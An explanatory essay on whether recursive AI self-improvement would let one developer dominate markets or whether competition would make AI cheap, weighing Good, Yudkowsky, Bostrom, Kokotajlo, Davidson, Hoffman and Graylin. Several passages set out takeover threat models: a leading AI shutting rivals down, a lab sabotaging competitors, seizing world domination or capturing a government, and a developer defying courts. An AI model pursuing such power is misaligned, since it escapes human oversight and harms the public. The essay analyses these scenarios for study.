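# Recursive Self-Improvement and the Economy: Could Transformative AI Make Markets and Competition Break Down?

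## What recursive self-improvement is, and what it would mean for markets to break down

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make even better ones. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a question about how intelligent machines could become, but it is also a question about business. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest current capability, and AI already writes much of their code. If one of them got a strong loop running before the others, it might improve its product faster than any rival could match. Some people think competition between firms would then stop working, while others think the same loop would leave AI developers with thin profit margins, like those of a water company.

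### Good's argument and the uses of the term

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one again. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

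"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better successor, the successor may be only slightly better, or may take a long time to design. A designer that is twice as able may face a problem four times as hard. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), called the missing premise a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, identify the same weakness using economic models, in which an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something that AI cannot supply for itself.

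Good's argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers. The loop is recursive because the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. Handing more work to AI does not by itself show that a laboratory has such a loop.

People also use the term for different things. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the uses in a research note. All of them involve models' abilities feeding back into the improvement of models. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help.

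Differences in how RSI is defined matter when companies make announcements. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described RSI in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". At about the same time, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI in current systems. The two companies may have agreed on the facts and used different definitions. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's piece, has since distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes both, along with rival terms from some sixty years.

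AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a strict definition of recursive self-improvement in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). The loop must be closed, each generation of models must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must lose no efficiency as it runs. Much more modest techniques also have "self" in their names, such as having a chatbot check and correct its own draft, which improves the draft but not the chatbot. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field's vocabulary conflates the two.

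Cunningham and colleagues avoid the quarrel by asking about *self-sustaining acceleration*, which they can define exactly. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI). Their simplest model tracks algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Acceleration is self-sustaining in this model if a one per cent rise in *A* increases the speed of improvement by more than one per cent, which economists would call an elasticity above 1.

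Suppose that efficiency doubles in the first year.

- With an elasticity of exactly 1, a doubled *A* also doubles the speed of improvement. The next doubling again takes a year, and growth is exponential.
- With an elasticity of ½, the speed rises only about 1.4-fold. The next doubling takes 1.4 years, the one after that takes two, and progress slowly fizzles out.
- With an elasticity of 2, the speed rises fourfold. The next doubling takes six months, then three, and on paper *A* reaches infinity at the end of the second year.

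No real process reaches infinity, and the elasticity would very likely fall as some input ran short. But even a temporary period above 1 could matter a great deal to a company whose rivals had not reached that threshold. In a first rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's feedback is below the threshold and rising.

RSI describes how AI systems improve, which distinguishes it from two related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable work that people can do, though definitions vary between contracts and authors. Lambert gives the colloquial definition as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Any of the three could arrive without the others. For example, an AI that could do every office job but cost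 more to run than the staff would be AGI, but it would have little effect on the economy.

RSI could also occur without transformation, and Cunningham and colleagues build a model of this. AI might become superb at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making training code run faster, while barely improving at running a hospital or negotiating a lease. The quickly checked tasks may be the ones that drive further self-improvement. Anthropic accepts a version of this point, saying that recursive improvement would not by itself suggest an immediate change in how markets function, because even a more intelligent system cannot learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use.

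### How an ordinary technology market works

Suppose every battery maker spends $100 on a battery and sells it for about that, and one firm finds a way to make the same battery for $60. It can charge $95, win as many customers as it can serve, and keep $35 on each sale. For a while the firm has market power, which is the ability to hold its price above cost without losing customers to rivals. Then rivals take the battery apart, hire away the firm's engineers, or wait for the patent to expire. Once several firms can make the battery for $60, competition pushes the price down towards $60. Buyers save about $40 on every battery from then on, and the innovator returns to ordinary profits unless it has found another improvement.

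Economists call these temporary gains Schumpeterian profits, after Joseph Schumpeter, who thought they drove capitalism. An innovation's *appropriation* is the share of its total value that its maker keeps as profit. In the battery example, appropriation starts high and falls towards zero.

The usual figure for the share innovators keep comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He derived equations for how much of a fall in costs should appear as profit and how much as lower prices, then applied them to productivity and profit data for the whole US business sector outside farming. He found that innovators captured roughly 7% of the value at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as others copied them. On an innovation worth $100 a year to society,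 the maker would earn $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than a dollar by the tenth, while society would still gain $100 each year. When later years are discounted, the maker's total comes to about 2.2% of the total social value. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the analysis to major industries and again found that innovators kept a minuscule share.

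NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's research, retells his parable about the technology stocks of the late 1990s. In it, the "new economy" makes up 5% of output, and its productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year at no cost. That adds about $75 billion a year in social value at first. If the new firms could keep 90% of such gains, their market value should rise by some $6 trillion, which is close to what happened between 1995 and 2000. The $6 trillion estimate depends on that 90% share, which is far higher than any in the postwar record.

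The estimate is a good starting point for thinking about AI, but it is not enough by itself to base a forecast on. It is an average over a whole economy, so it does not show that a few firms kept far more. The yearly decay of a fifth is partly Nordhaus's judgement. None of the innovations in the data made its owner much faster at producing the next one. A company that kept only a small share could still be large. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world's wealth, 2.2% of that would be $220 billion a year.

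Imitation ends an innovator's profits, so anyone who expects a lasting AI monopoly has to explain why imitation would fail. RSI could be the reason, because by the time a rival has copied this year's model, the leader's self-improvement loop may have produced one so much better that the copy is hardly worth buying. Whether that would happen depends on how strong the loop is and whether its gains stay inside one company.

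### Three things that "break down" can mean

People who worry that RSI would break the market often run together three claims that need different evidence.

*One developer eliminates the other AI developers.* This would be true if, for a lasting period, no other company could offer a model that the leader's customers would accept as a substitute. The rivals might close, sell themselves, or survive by reselling the leader's product. Having the best model or the most customers is not enough. Lambert sees two or three laboratories consolidating as an oligopoly, a concentrated market in which customers can still switch. The test is whether the leader could raise its price far above cost and keep it there. Bankruptcies alone would be weak evidence, since developers might also fail because AI had become too cheap to be profitable, as in the battery example.

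*One developer displaces firms throughout the economy.* Here the developer, or companies it owns, would have to take over the business of established firms in many unrelated industries, such as accounting, freight and drug discovery. If ten thousand start-ups instead rented AI from several suppliers and ruined the old accounting firms, that would still be ordinary competition, even though it would hurt the accountants.

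*One developer can ignore its contracts and the law.* This means that the company breaks a contract or a statute, a court orders it to comply or pay, and it ignores the order without consequence. A company that breaks a contract and pays the damages is still subject to the law, as is one that successfully lobbies for a weaker law. The claim therefore depends as much on whether the state enforces court orders as on what the company does.

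Each of the three outcomes could happen without the other two, as an imaginary developer, Alder, illustrates. Suppose first that Alder's models improve so quickly that every competitor stops training its own. Alder then rents its AI at a high price to banks, trucking companies and hospitals, which all stay in business, and it pays its suppliers and obeys the courts. Alder has eliminated its AI rivals, but neither of the other two outcomes has occurred.

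In a different version of the story, Alder's rivals keep up and their models sell well. But Alder starts new companies that use its models and are built around AI from the first day. These undercut the old insurers, hauliers and law firms, which can rent equally good AI elsewhere but take years to reorganise around it. Alder displaces firms across the economy even though it still has competitors in AI and its contracts remain intact.

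In a final version, Alder has strong rivals and owns no business outside AI, but its systems run the government's payments and much of the country's air defence, and replacing them would take years. When Alder stops paying the owner of a data centre and defies the court's judgment, no minister is willing to have Alder's assets seized. Alder is above the law for the time being, even though the market is otherwise competitive.

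The three would reinforce each other. A developer with no AI rivals could refuse to sell to the firms it meant to displace, and a government that depended on one company for most of its tax revenue would be reluctant to punish it. But each of the three needs its own argument. Proof that Alder could outpace the other laboratories would not show that it could run a freight company, let alone defy a court.

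There are three broad views on how likely any of this is. The first is that a developer whose AI improves itself could pull so far ahead that neither its AI rivals nor firms in other industries could survive against it. The essay *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* argues instead that self-improvement would lead developers with similar hardware and data to much the same product, and that their margins would be low. The third view is that power stays spread among many firms, partly because progress also needs scarce chips, energy and human institutions. Another reason, which the economist Robin Hanson gave in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), is that large systems improve through many small gains that come mostly from the people who build and use them.

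## The case that a self-improving leader could displace every competitor

In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked his blog's readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It will sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements to itself, and use each generation of tools to build the next until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

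Hanson was sceptical. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought an AI could do something like this, and the two argued about it for weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky said, though, that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way.

### The argument in premises

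With AI in place of the tools, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The developer with the best AI gets the biggest speed-up.
3. Its lead over other developers therefore grows.
4. Sufficiently advanced AI can do the work of any firm, and do it better or more cheaply.
5. So the leader can outcompete its AI rivals, and then everyone else.

Most people who take this argument seriously defend only parts of it, and some are thinking of countries rather than companies. The first premise is the least controversial. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, American frontier developers will go from a few thousand staff each to effective workforces of tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. This prediction leaves open how much faster the research would go.

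The claim that one developer eliminates the others depends on the first three premises. It also depends on customers caring how far ahead the leader's model is, because rivals could stay in business by selling last year's model if it were good enough for most jobs.

The claim that one developer displaces firms throughout the economy depends on the fourth premise. It doesn't require a growing lead, since Alder's start-ups beat the old insurers even though Alder had strong AI rivals. But it is much more plausible if the leader is far ahead and keeps its best AI to itself, because other firms then can't rent anything as good.

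None of this shows that the leading developer could ignore its contracts. To do that, it would also need a government that can't or won't enforce a judgment against it.

### Why a small lead might become a large one

Knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, yet the most advanced country doesn't pull steadily away from the rest. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributes this to knowledge crossing borders. China was growing at about 8% a year when he wrote and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. By contrast, genetic improvements in the human line never reached chimpanzees, who fell further and further behind.

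A self-improving AI would pull away from its rivals if its improvements stayed with it, as humans' improvements stayed with humans. According to Yudkowsky, this would be likely if there are few leading projects, they don't publish their research, their designs differ so much that one project's improvements are useless to another, and the leader starts its self-improvement loop with an algorithm that nobody else has. He thinks a lead of only seven days could then widen until the leading AI was able to shut its competitors down or restrict their growth. At the opposite extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, laggards catch up easily, and no single project can achieve explosive growth in intelligence by itself.

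Yudkowsky leans towards a single winner, mainly because he expects the returns on self-improvement to be very large, and large enough returns would outweigh every other factor. If a trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it within the same five seconds. He calls this example too extreme to be plausible even to him, but it shows that his conclusion about competition depends on how strong he expects the feedback to be.

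How long each round of the loop takes also matters. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, every 10,000 neutrons led to about 10,006 in the next round, and the total doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that without this delay, the same gain per round would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software can begin the next round at once, but one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

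In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky also imagined a nanofactory, a machine that could assemble almost anything from atoms, including more nanofactories. He thought it might let its owner take over the world because it "swallows its own supply chain". A modern computer sent back to 1950 wouldn't, in his view, because nobody there could build the factories to make more. He then supposed that the researchers were software running ten thousand times as fast as a human brain. They would do about a year of thinking in fifty minutes, so a group that found a 50% speed-up fifty minutes before its rivals might use the time to find two more. Today's developers are somewhere between these extremes, automating their research but still buying their chips from other companies.

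The end of this process is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other areas large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the leading project will probably get one "even if the takeoff is not fast", meaning that it could take months or years. He expects growth to accelerate once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. The leader could then stop the others before they caught up. A company with this advantage would have much more power than a monopoly, because it could defy courts as well as beat competitors.

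### What a six-month lead is worth

Whether a lead grows depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one six months behind the other.

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a leader six months ahead stays 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as capable as the follower, even as the absolute gap widens. The ratio stays constant when the feedback has an elasticity of exactly 1. With a lower elasticity, the ratio shrinks towards 1.

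With an elasticity of 2, capability equals 1 divided by the number of years left until it becomes infinite. The follower always has half a year longer to go than the leader.

| Time left for the leader | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 year (about five weeks) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.01 year (about four days) | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

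The follower's capability roughly triples in a year, while the leader's rises a hundredfold. With Yudkowsky's seven-day lead, the gap likewise widens, from 8 times the follower's capability when the leader has a day left to 169 times when it has an hour left.

So exponential self-improvement, however fast, isn't enough to make the leader's relative advantage grow. The feedback has to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for long enough. Growth would also hit some limit, and a follower on the same path would reach it six months later. The leader therefore has about six months to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one, perhaps by buying up the world's chips or sabotaging its rivals.

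A ratio of 6 means that the leader's methods make each training dollar go six times as far as its rival's, not that the leader has six times the income or customers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a rough illustration of how ability rises with spending on training. He supposes that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. On that scale, a developer whose methods make each dollar go 3.2 times as far would solve only about ten percentage points more of the tasks than its rival. Even a ratio of 51 would give a lead of only about 34 points.

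How much those points are worth depends on the customer. If the leader's model can finish jobs that would take a person 32 hours, and the follower's can manage only 10-hour jobs, a firm whose jobs all take an hour will buy whichever model is cheaper. But a firm trying to patent a drug before its competitors may pay almost anything for the better model, because the second to file gets nothing. Market share also depends on chips. If the leader doesn't have enough to serve everyone who wants its model, the remaining customers will go to the follower. With a capability ratio of 3.2, the leader could therefore have the same market share as the follower or nearly the whole market.

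### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The table assumes that the follower stays exactly six months behind. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo first thought that a leader could widen that gap, but later found a mistake in his reasoning.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, responded to people who expected AI progress to be gradual and widely shared, like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He accepted their forecast but argued that one project might still win. He thought an industrial-era country with a 30-year lead could have conquered the rest of the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance that a single project would get a decisive strategic advantage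 at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that one project could get ahead of all the others without producing more innovations than they do combined. In the model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them. Every project can use the public ideas, but only the leader can also use the leader's hoard, so it can have the most ideas in total without producing most of them. He didn't expect leaks to undo this, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also didn't expect the leader to run out of money and have to sell its secrets, since DeepMind's parent company was then covering losses of something like a billion dollars a year.

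Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project hoards everything, the leader's stock of extra ideas grows while its lead in months stays the same. Similarly, if two identical cars accelerate down the same slip road three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

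If most ideas are public, the leader's lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes 10% of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public sources. The leader gets slightly further ahead in ideas, but because everyone is making discoveries much faster, the follower closes the gap in far less time. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

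This is a serious problem for the third premise, and RSI is the most natural way around it. If the leader's own AI did most of the research that mattered, the wind would be weak and the lead might hold. Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He imagined such a corporation taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, rather than fighting it.

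Secrets may also get out too slowly to matter. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter points out that people leak, spy and copy at a human pace. If technology advances much faster, a stolen design could be out of date before the thief had built anything with it. The commenter thinks that even a small country, if nobody attacked or blockaded it, could definitely outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, and might do so with a head start of months.

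### Hoffman's objection

The argument so far assumes that the leader would do best by working on itself, which Ben Hoffman doubts. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, he points out that for the argument to hold, self-improvement has to be the fastest route to better AI, not just a fast one. If an AI could improve sooner by selling its services and buying what it needed, the best AI projects would be the ones that traded most, and their progress would depend on everyone else's.

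His model has two inputs, software and hardware. The AI is best placed to design its own software, but it has to buy hardware. Its intelligence depends on the two multiplied together. Suppose both start at 1 and the AI has ten units of effort, each of which adds 1 to either input.

- If it spends everything on its own software, it ends up with 11 × 1 = 11.
- If it spends half its effort earning money for hardware, it ends up with 6 × 6 = 36.

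In Hoffman's model, the AI should always split its effort in half when the inputs matter equally, even if hardware keeps getting cheaper. An UberTool that worked only on its tools would lose to a rival that took paying customers. Hanson's own counter-case goes further, since he thinks many of the improvements would have to come from outside.

The best reply is that competitors can buy the same hardware as the leader but not the algorithms it keeps secret. The leader can therefore sell services and buy chips with the proceeds while keeping its software improvements to itself. Hoffman agrees that if the leader put most of its effort into these private improvements, the result would begin to look like the original story about RSI. Yudkowsky adds that an AI would have no reason to sell a discovery, even for a billion dollars, if it could use the discovery quickly enough to outgrow the buyer.

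In 2008 Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect an AI's improvements to stay with that AI. AI programs differed so much that one could hardly use another's improvements, and an AI would find it far easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI built differently. This reason is much weaker now. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had essentially replicated o1, a model trained to reason step by step that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. He also said that every frontier developer regularly finds ways to get more out of its compute. By 2013 Yudkowsky had conceded that chess programs improved faster once their makers shared code, and that this made a world of many trading AIs easier to imagine.

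The reply to Hoffman therefore depends on the leader keeping its methods secret, which is at least possible. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely out of public view. But the leader would also have to sell enough AI to pay for its chips, and its rivals can learn from what it sells.

### From the AI market to the whole economy

A leader that beat its AI rivals would have the best accountants, lawyers and engineers in the world, but no lorries and few factories. Tom Davidson considers how much that matters in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

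Davidson begins with countries. Today economic growth is roughly exponential, so a country with eight times the output of another keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. After AGI, countries could spend their output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and bigger economies might then grow faster. In his simplest model, a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate, and the largest country ends up with nearly all of the world's output.

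Trade changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

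He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American companies would compete to sell AI to foreign factories, where most of the world's machines and manual workers are. A German manufacturer might keep most of the gains if several AI companies were offering to help it, but if only one could, that company might charge a monopoly price and take most of them. So even when AI can do any firm's thinking, who profits depends on whether the AI developer still has rivals.

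Amodei's remarks about a lasting lead are also about countries. He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make smarter ones. In the same essay he expected several American companies to have the chips they needed, so he wasn't predicting that one company would beat the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner is more confident. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects that the leaders' GDP would "trounce those behind" within at most a decade, but he too is writing about nations.

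Davidson extends his argument to a single company, which he thinks could outgrow the rest of the world in two stages. The company would first gain a monopoly on frontier AI by automating its research before anyone else, then securing its lead by buying most of the world's AI compute. It could afford this because investors would prefer it and because its better algorithms would get more out of each chip. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

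Next, the company has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another developer catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, which is too much for the company to buy. Davidson generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of factories and robots that can build copies of themselves, and that it has nine months. If this capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. If it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion in nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion.

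He called this outcome plausible but unlikely. He later added that it was more plausible than he first thought, because the company would start building with the much better AI it had after its software improvements, rather than with the first AGI.

A company could ruin many firms without owning half the world's capital. Accountancy and much legal work need little more than compute, so a developer with a large enough lead could take them over without building factories. Freight and manufacturing would take longer, and Davidson's arithmetic applies to them. A company can also refuse sales that would help others catch up, which gives it an advantage over a country, whose businesses compete to make those sales. But a company building factories and robots on that scale would gain the means to make weapons, and Davidson expects its government to have very strong reasons to step in.

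## The case that competition would make powerful AI cheap and its makers ordinary

The company in Davidson's scenario needs a monopoly on frontier AI before it can outgrow anyone, and many people doubt that any developer would get one. Some think self-improvement would make a monopoly less likely, because it would leave all developers selling much the same thing. *AGI companies won't profit from AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument in the most detail.

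### From self-improvement to identical products

The essay starts by pointing out that developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and train on much the same text. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the same point about the text, most of which is open to anyone willing to process it. The developers differ mainly in their software and in the data they collect from users. No developer's software is close to the best possible, so an AI that is good at research has plenty to improve.

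Suppose the best possible software would get 100 units of performance out of a given set of chips and data. Alder's software gets 20 and a rival's, Birch's, gets 10, so Alder's AI is twice as good. Self-improvement then takes Alder to 95 and, some time later, Birch to 93. Alder is still ahead, but few customers would notice. The essay's argument also works without a single best design, as long as many designs perform about equally well once an AI has had the time and compute to refine them.

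Specialised products wouldn't help Alder much, because an AI that could build a good legal model for Alder could build one for Birch too. Lower running costs wouldn't help much either. Companies would use the same chips, and the AI would write the software that runs on them. Once everyone had moved their servers to Iceland for cheap power and free cooling, there would be little left to compete on, according to the essay.

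The essay admits that this could take a long time and a lot of money. It describes the market after both developers have powerful AI, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom worry about what the leader does before then, so they could all be right.

The assumption about chips is also weaker than it looks, because Google trains frontier models and designs its own chips, called TPUs. The essay answers that a developer with better chips could sell them to the others, and its profit would then come from chips rather than AI. Google does supply TPUs to Anthropic, which also uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But the essay gives no reason why a company with the best chips would have to keep selling them.

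### Why two identical sellers are enough

Suppose Alder and Birch now sell exactly the same AI. An hour of its work costs either company $1 in chips and electricity. Customers want 1,000 hours a day, and each hour is worth $30 to them. Both companies charge $10 an hour and each sells 500 hours a day, so each makes a profit of 500 × $9 = $4,500 a day.

If Birch cuts its price to $9.90, it gets all the customers and makes $8,900. Alder then has to cut to $9.80 or sell nothing. The cuts stop at $1, since below that a seller would lose money on every hour. Customers then keep $29 of the $30, and neither company makes a profit.

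Economists call this Bertrand competition. A third or fourth seller would make no difference to the price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) dates the start of competition-driven price cuts in AI to May 2024. *Is AI Really Eating the World?* extends the reasoning to AGI. It argues that capabilities spread so quickly between developers that several would probably reach AGI at about the same time, and most of the gains would then go to users, such as drug companies that use it to find better drugs.

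The example assumes that customers will switch for ten cents. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains why they might not. A company that has adapted its prompts, safety checks and workflows to one model has to redo that work for another, even if the second model is just as capable. If switching to Birch costs customers the equivalent of $2 an hour, Alder can charge them almost $3 without losing them. This protection might not last, though, because a capable AI could redo the prompts and workflows.

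The example also assumes that each company has enough chips to serve everybody. If Birch can supply only 600 of the 1,000 hours, Alder can wait for Birch to sell out and charge nearly $30 for the remaining 400. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes such a limit in its model of the AI market, and prices in the model stay above cost even under intense competition.

### What a better model can charge

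Suppose an hour of Alder's AI is worth $40 to a customer and an hour of Birch's is worth $30. Running either still costs $1. If Birch charges $1, its customers gain $29. Alder has to offer them at least as much, so it can charge up to $11 and make a $10 profit.

That $10 is the difference in value between the two models. More generally, the better seller's margin is the extra value of its model minus the extra cost of running it. If Alder's model cost $5 an hour to run, the margin would be $6. If both models cost $1 an hour again but Birch's improved until it was worth $38, the margin would be only $2, even though Alder's model would be just as useful as before.

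Some customers value quality more than others. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models this by assigning each user a value for an extra unit of quality. Suppose that several companies sell AI of Birch's quality for $1 an hour, and customers want 100 hours a day for each of three jobs. Alder's better model is worth an extra $1 an hour for routine emails, $10 for programming and $50 for drug design. Alder has to charge everyone the same price, and customers choose Alder when the two offers are equally good.

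| Alder's price per hour | Jobs it wins | Alder's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | Emails, programming, drug design | $300 |
| $11 | Programming, drug design | $2,000 |
| $51 | Drug design | $5,000 |

Alder earns the most by charging $51 and leaving two-thirds of the market to the cheap sellers, who make no profit. So AI could be very cheap for most purposes while the maker of the best system earned a great deal.

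There are already signs of this split. Vercel, a platform for software developers, routes requests to many AI models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, handled more than half of the text on Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

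The cheap seller in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* makes its model by distillation, training it on the outputs of the leader's model to copy its abilities. Each further batch of outputs helps less than the one before, and the copy never becomes quite as good as the original. In the paper's analysis, copying therefore reduces the leader's margin but doesn't eliminate it.

### The fast follower

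The economist Parker Whitfill has suggested that rivals could do more than copy the leading model: they could use it to train a better one. If OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The rival would have the best model in the world without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If each generation costs $10 billion, OpenAI would have spent $20 billion since GPT-6, while the rival would have spent $10 billion plus whatever it paid to use GPT-8. A rival that reaches the frontier later and more cheaply is called a fast follower.

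In effect, the follower hires the leader's AI as its research staff. If the leader sells access to its AI, every developer that can pay for it gets much of the research speed-up too. This is a problem for the view that the developer with the best AI gets the biggest speed-up. A stronger self-improvement loop makes the problem worse, because the leader is then selling its rivals more help.

But OpenAI has GPT-8 too, and would probably have used it for some time before selling it. Unless OpenAI stopped working, the follower would be more likely to end up close behind than in front. The follower would also need its own compute and a decent training system that GPT-8 could improve. Still, a follower can hurt the leader without overtaking it, as Birch did when it got close enough to cut Alder's margin from $10 to $2.

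OpenAI could forbid customers to build competing models with GPT-8, but Whitfill asks how it would enforce the ban, legally or technically. It could also keep GPT-8 for its own researchers, but that would be expensive. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that held back every model for six months would therefore have to persuade most of its customers to settle for an older one.

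### Graylin's case against a windfall

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who researches the economics of AI at Stanford, thinks that even the first company to reach AGI would get much less than its investors hope. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) says many investors expect the winner to collect roughly what the world pays its white-collar workers, about $30 trillion a year. He finds the same assumption in the stock market filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The filing puts the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion.

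Graylin's main objection is that the wages AI replaced wouldn't turn into revenue for its developers. If AI let bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf wouldn't still sell for $4, because competition would push the price towards $0.40. By the same reasoning, if AI could do $30 trillion of office work at a tenth of the cost, competing developers would collect about $3 trillion and spend most of it on chips and electricity. The firms using the AI would keep the other $27 trillion until competition forced them to pass it on to consumers.

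As evidence that the value goes to users, Graylin cites a study he co-wrote of 51 successful AI projects in businesses. Similar technology gave very different results, which he and his co-authors attributed to the organisation rather than the model. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents worked alone and referred only some cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve the work. The AI developer doesn't collect the extra gain. However, the projects used broadly similar models, so the study can't show how much customers would pay for a far better one.

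Graylin also expects most customers to choose AI that is good enough. He compares frontier models to supercars in a world that runs on buses and mopeds, and thinks the buses will be cheap open-weight models from China. Frontier developers would then face rising training costs and falling prices. Higher usage could offset this for a while, but he expects demand to level off eventually, as energy use per person did in rich countries.

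He cites Cisco, which made the equipment that ran the internet, as a warning. In March 2000 it was the world's most valuable company, worth about $555 billion. It then lost more than 85% of its value in two years, and its shares didn't return to their peak until December 2025. But Cisco's revenue kept growing and its profits recovered. Investors had paid too much for a successful company, which is a different problem from a product's price falling to cost.

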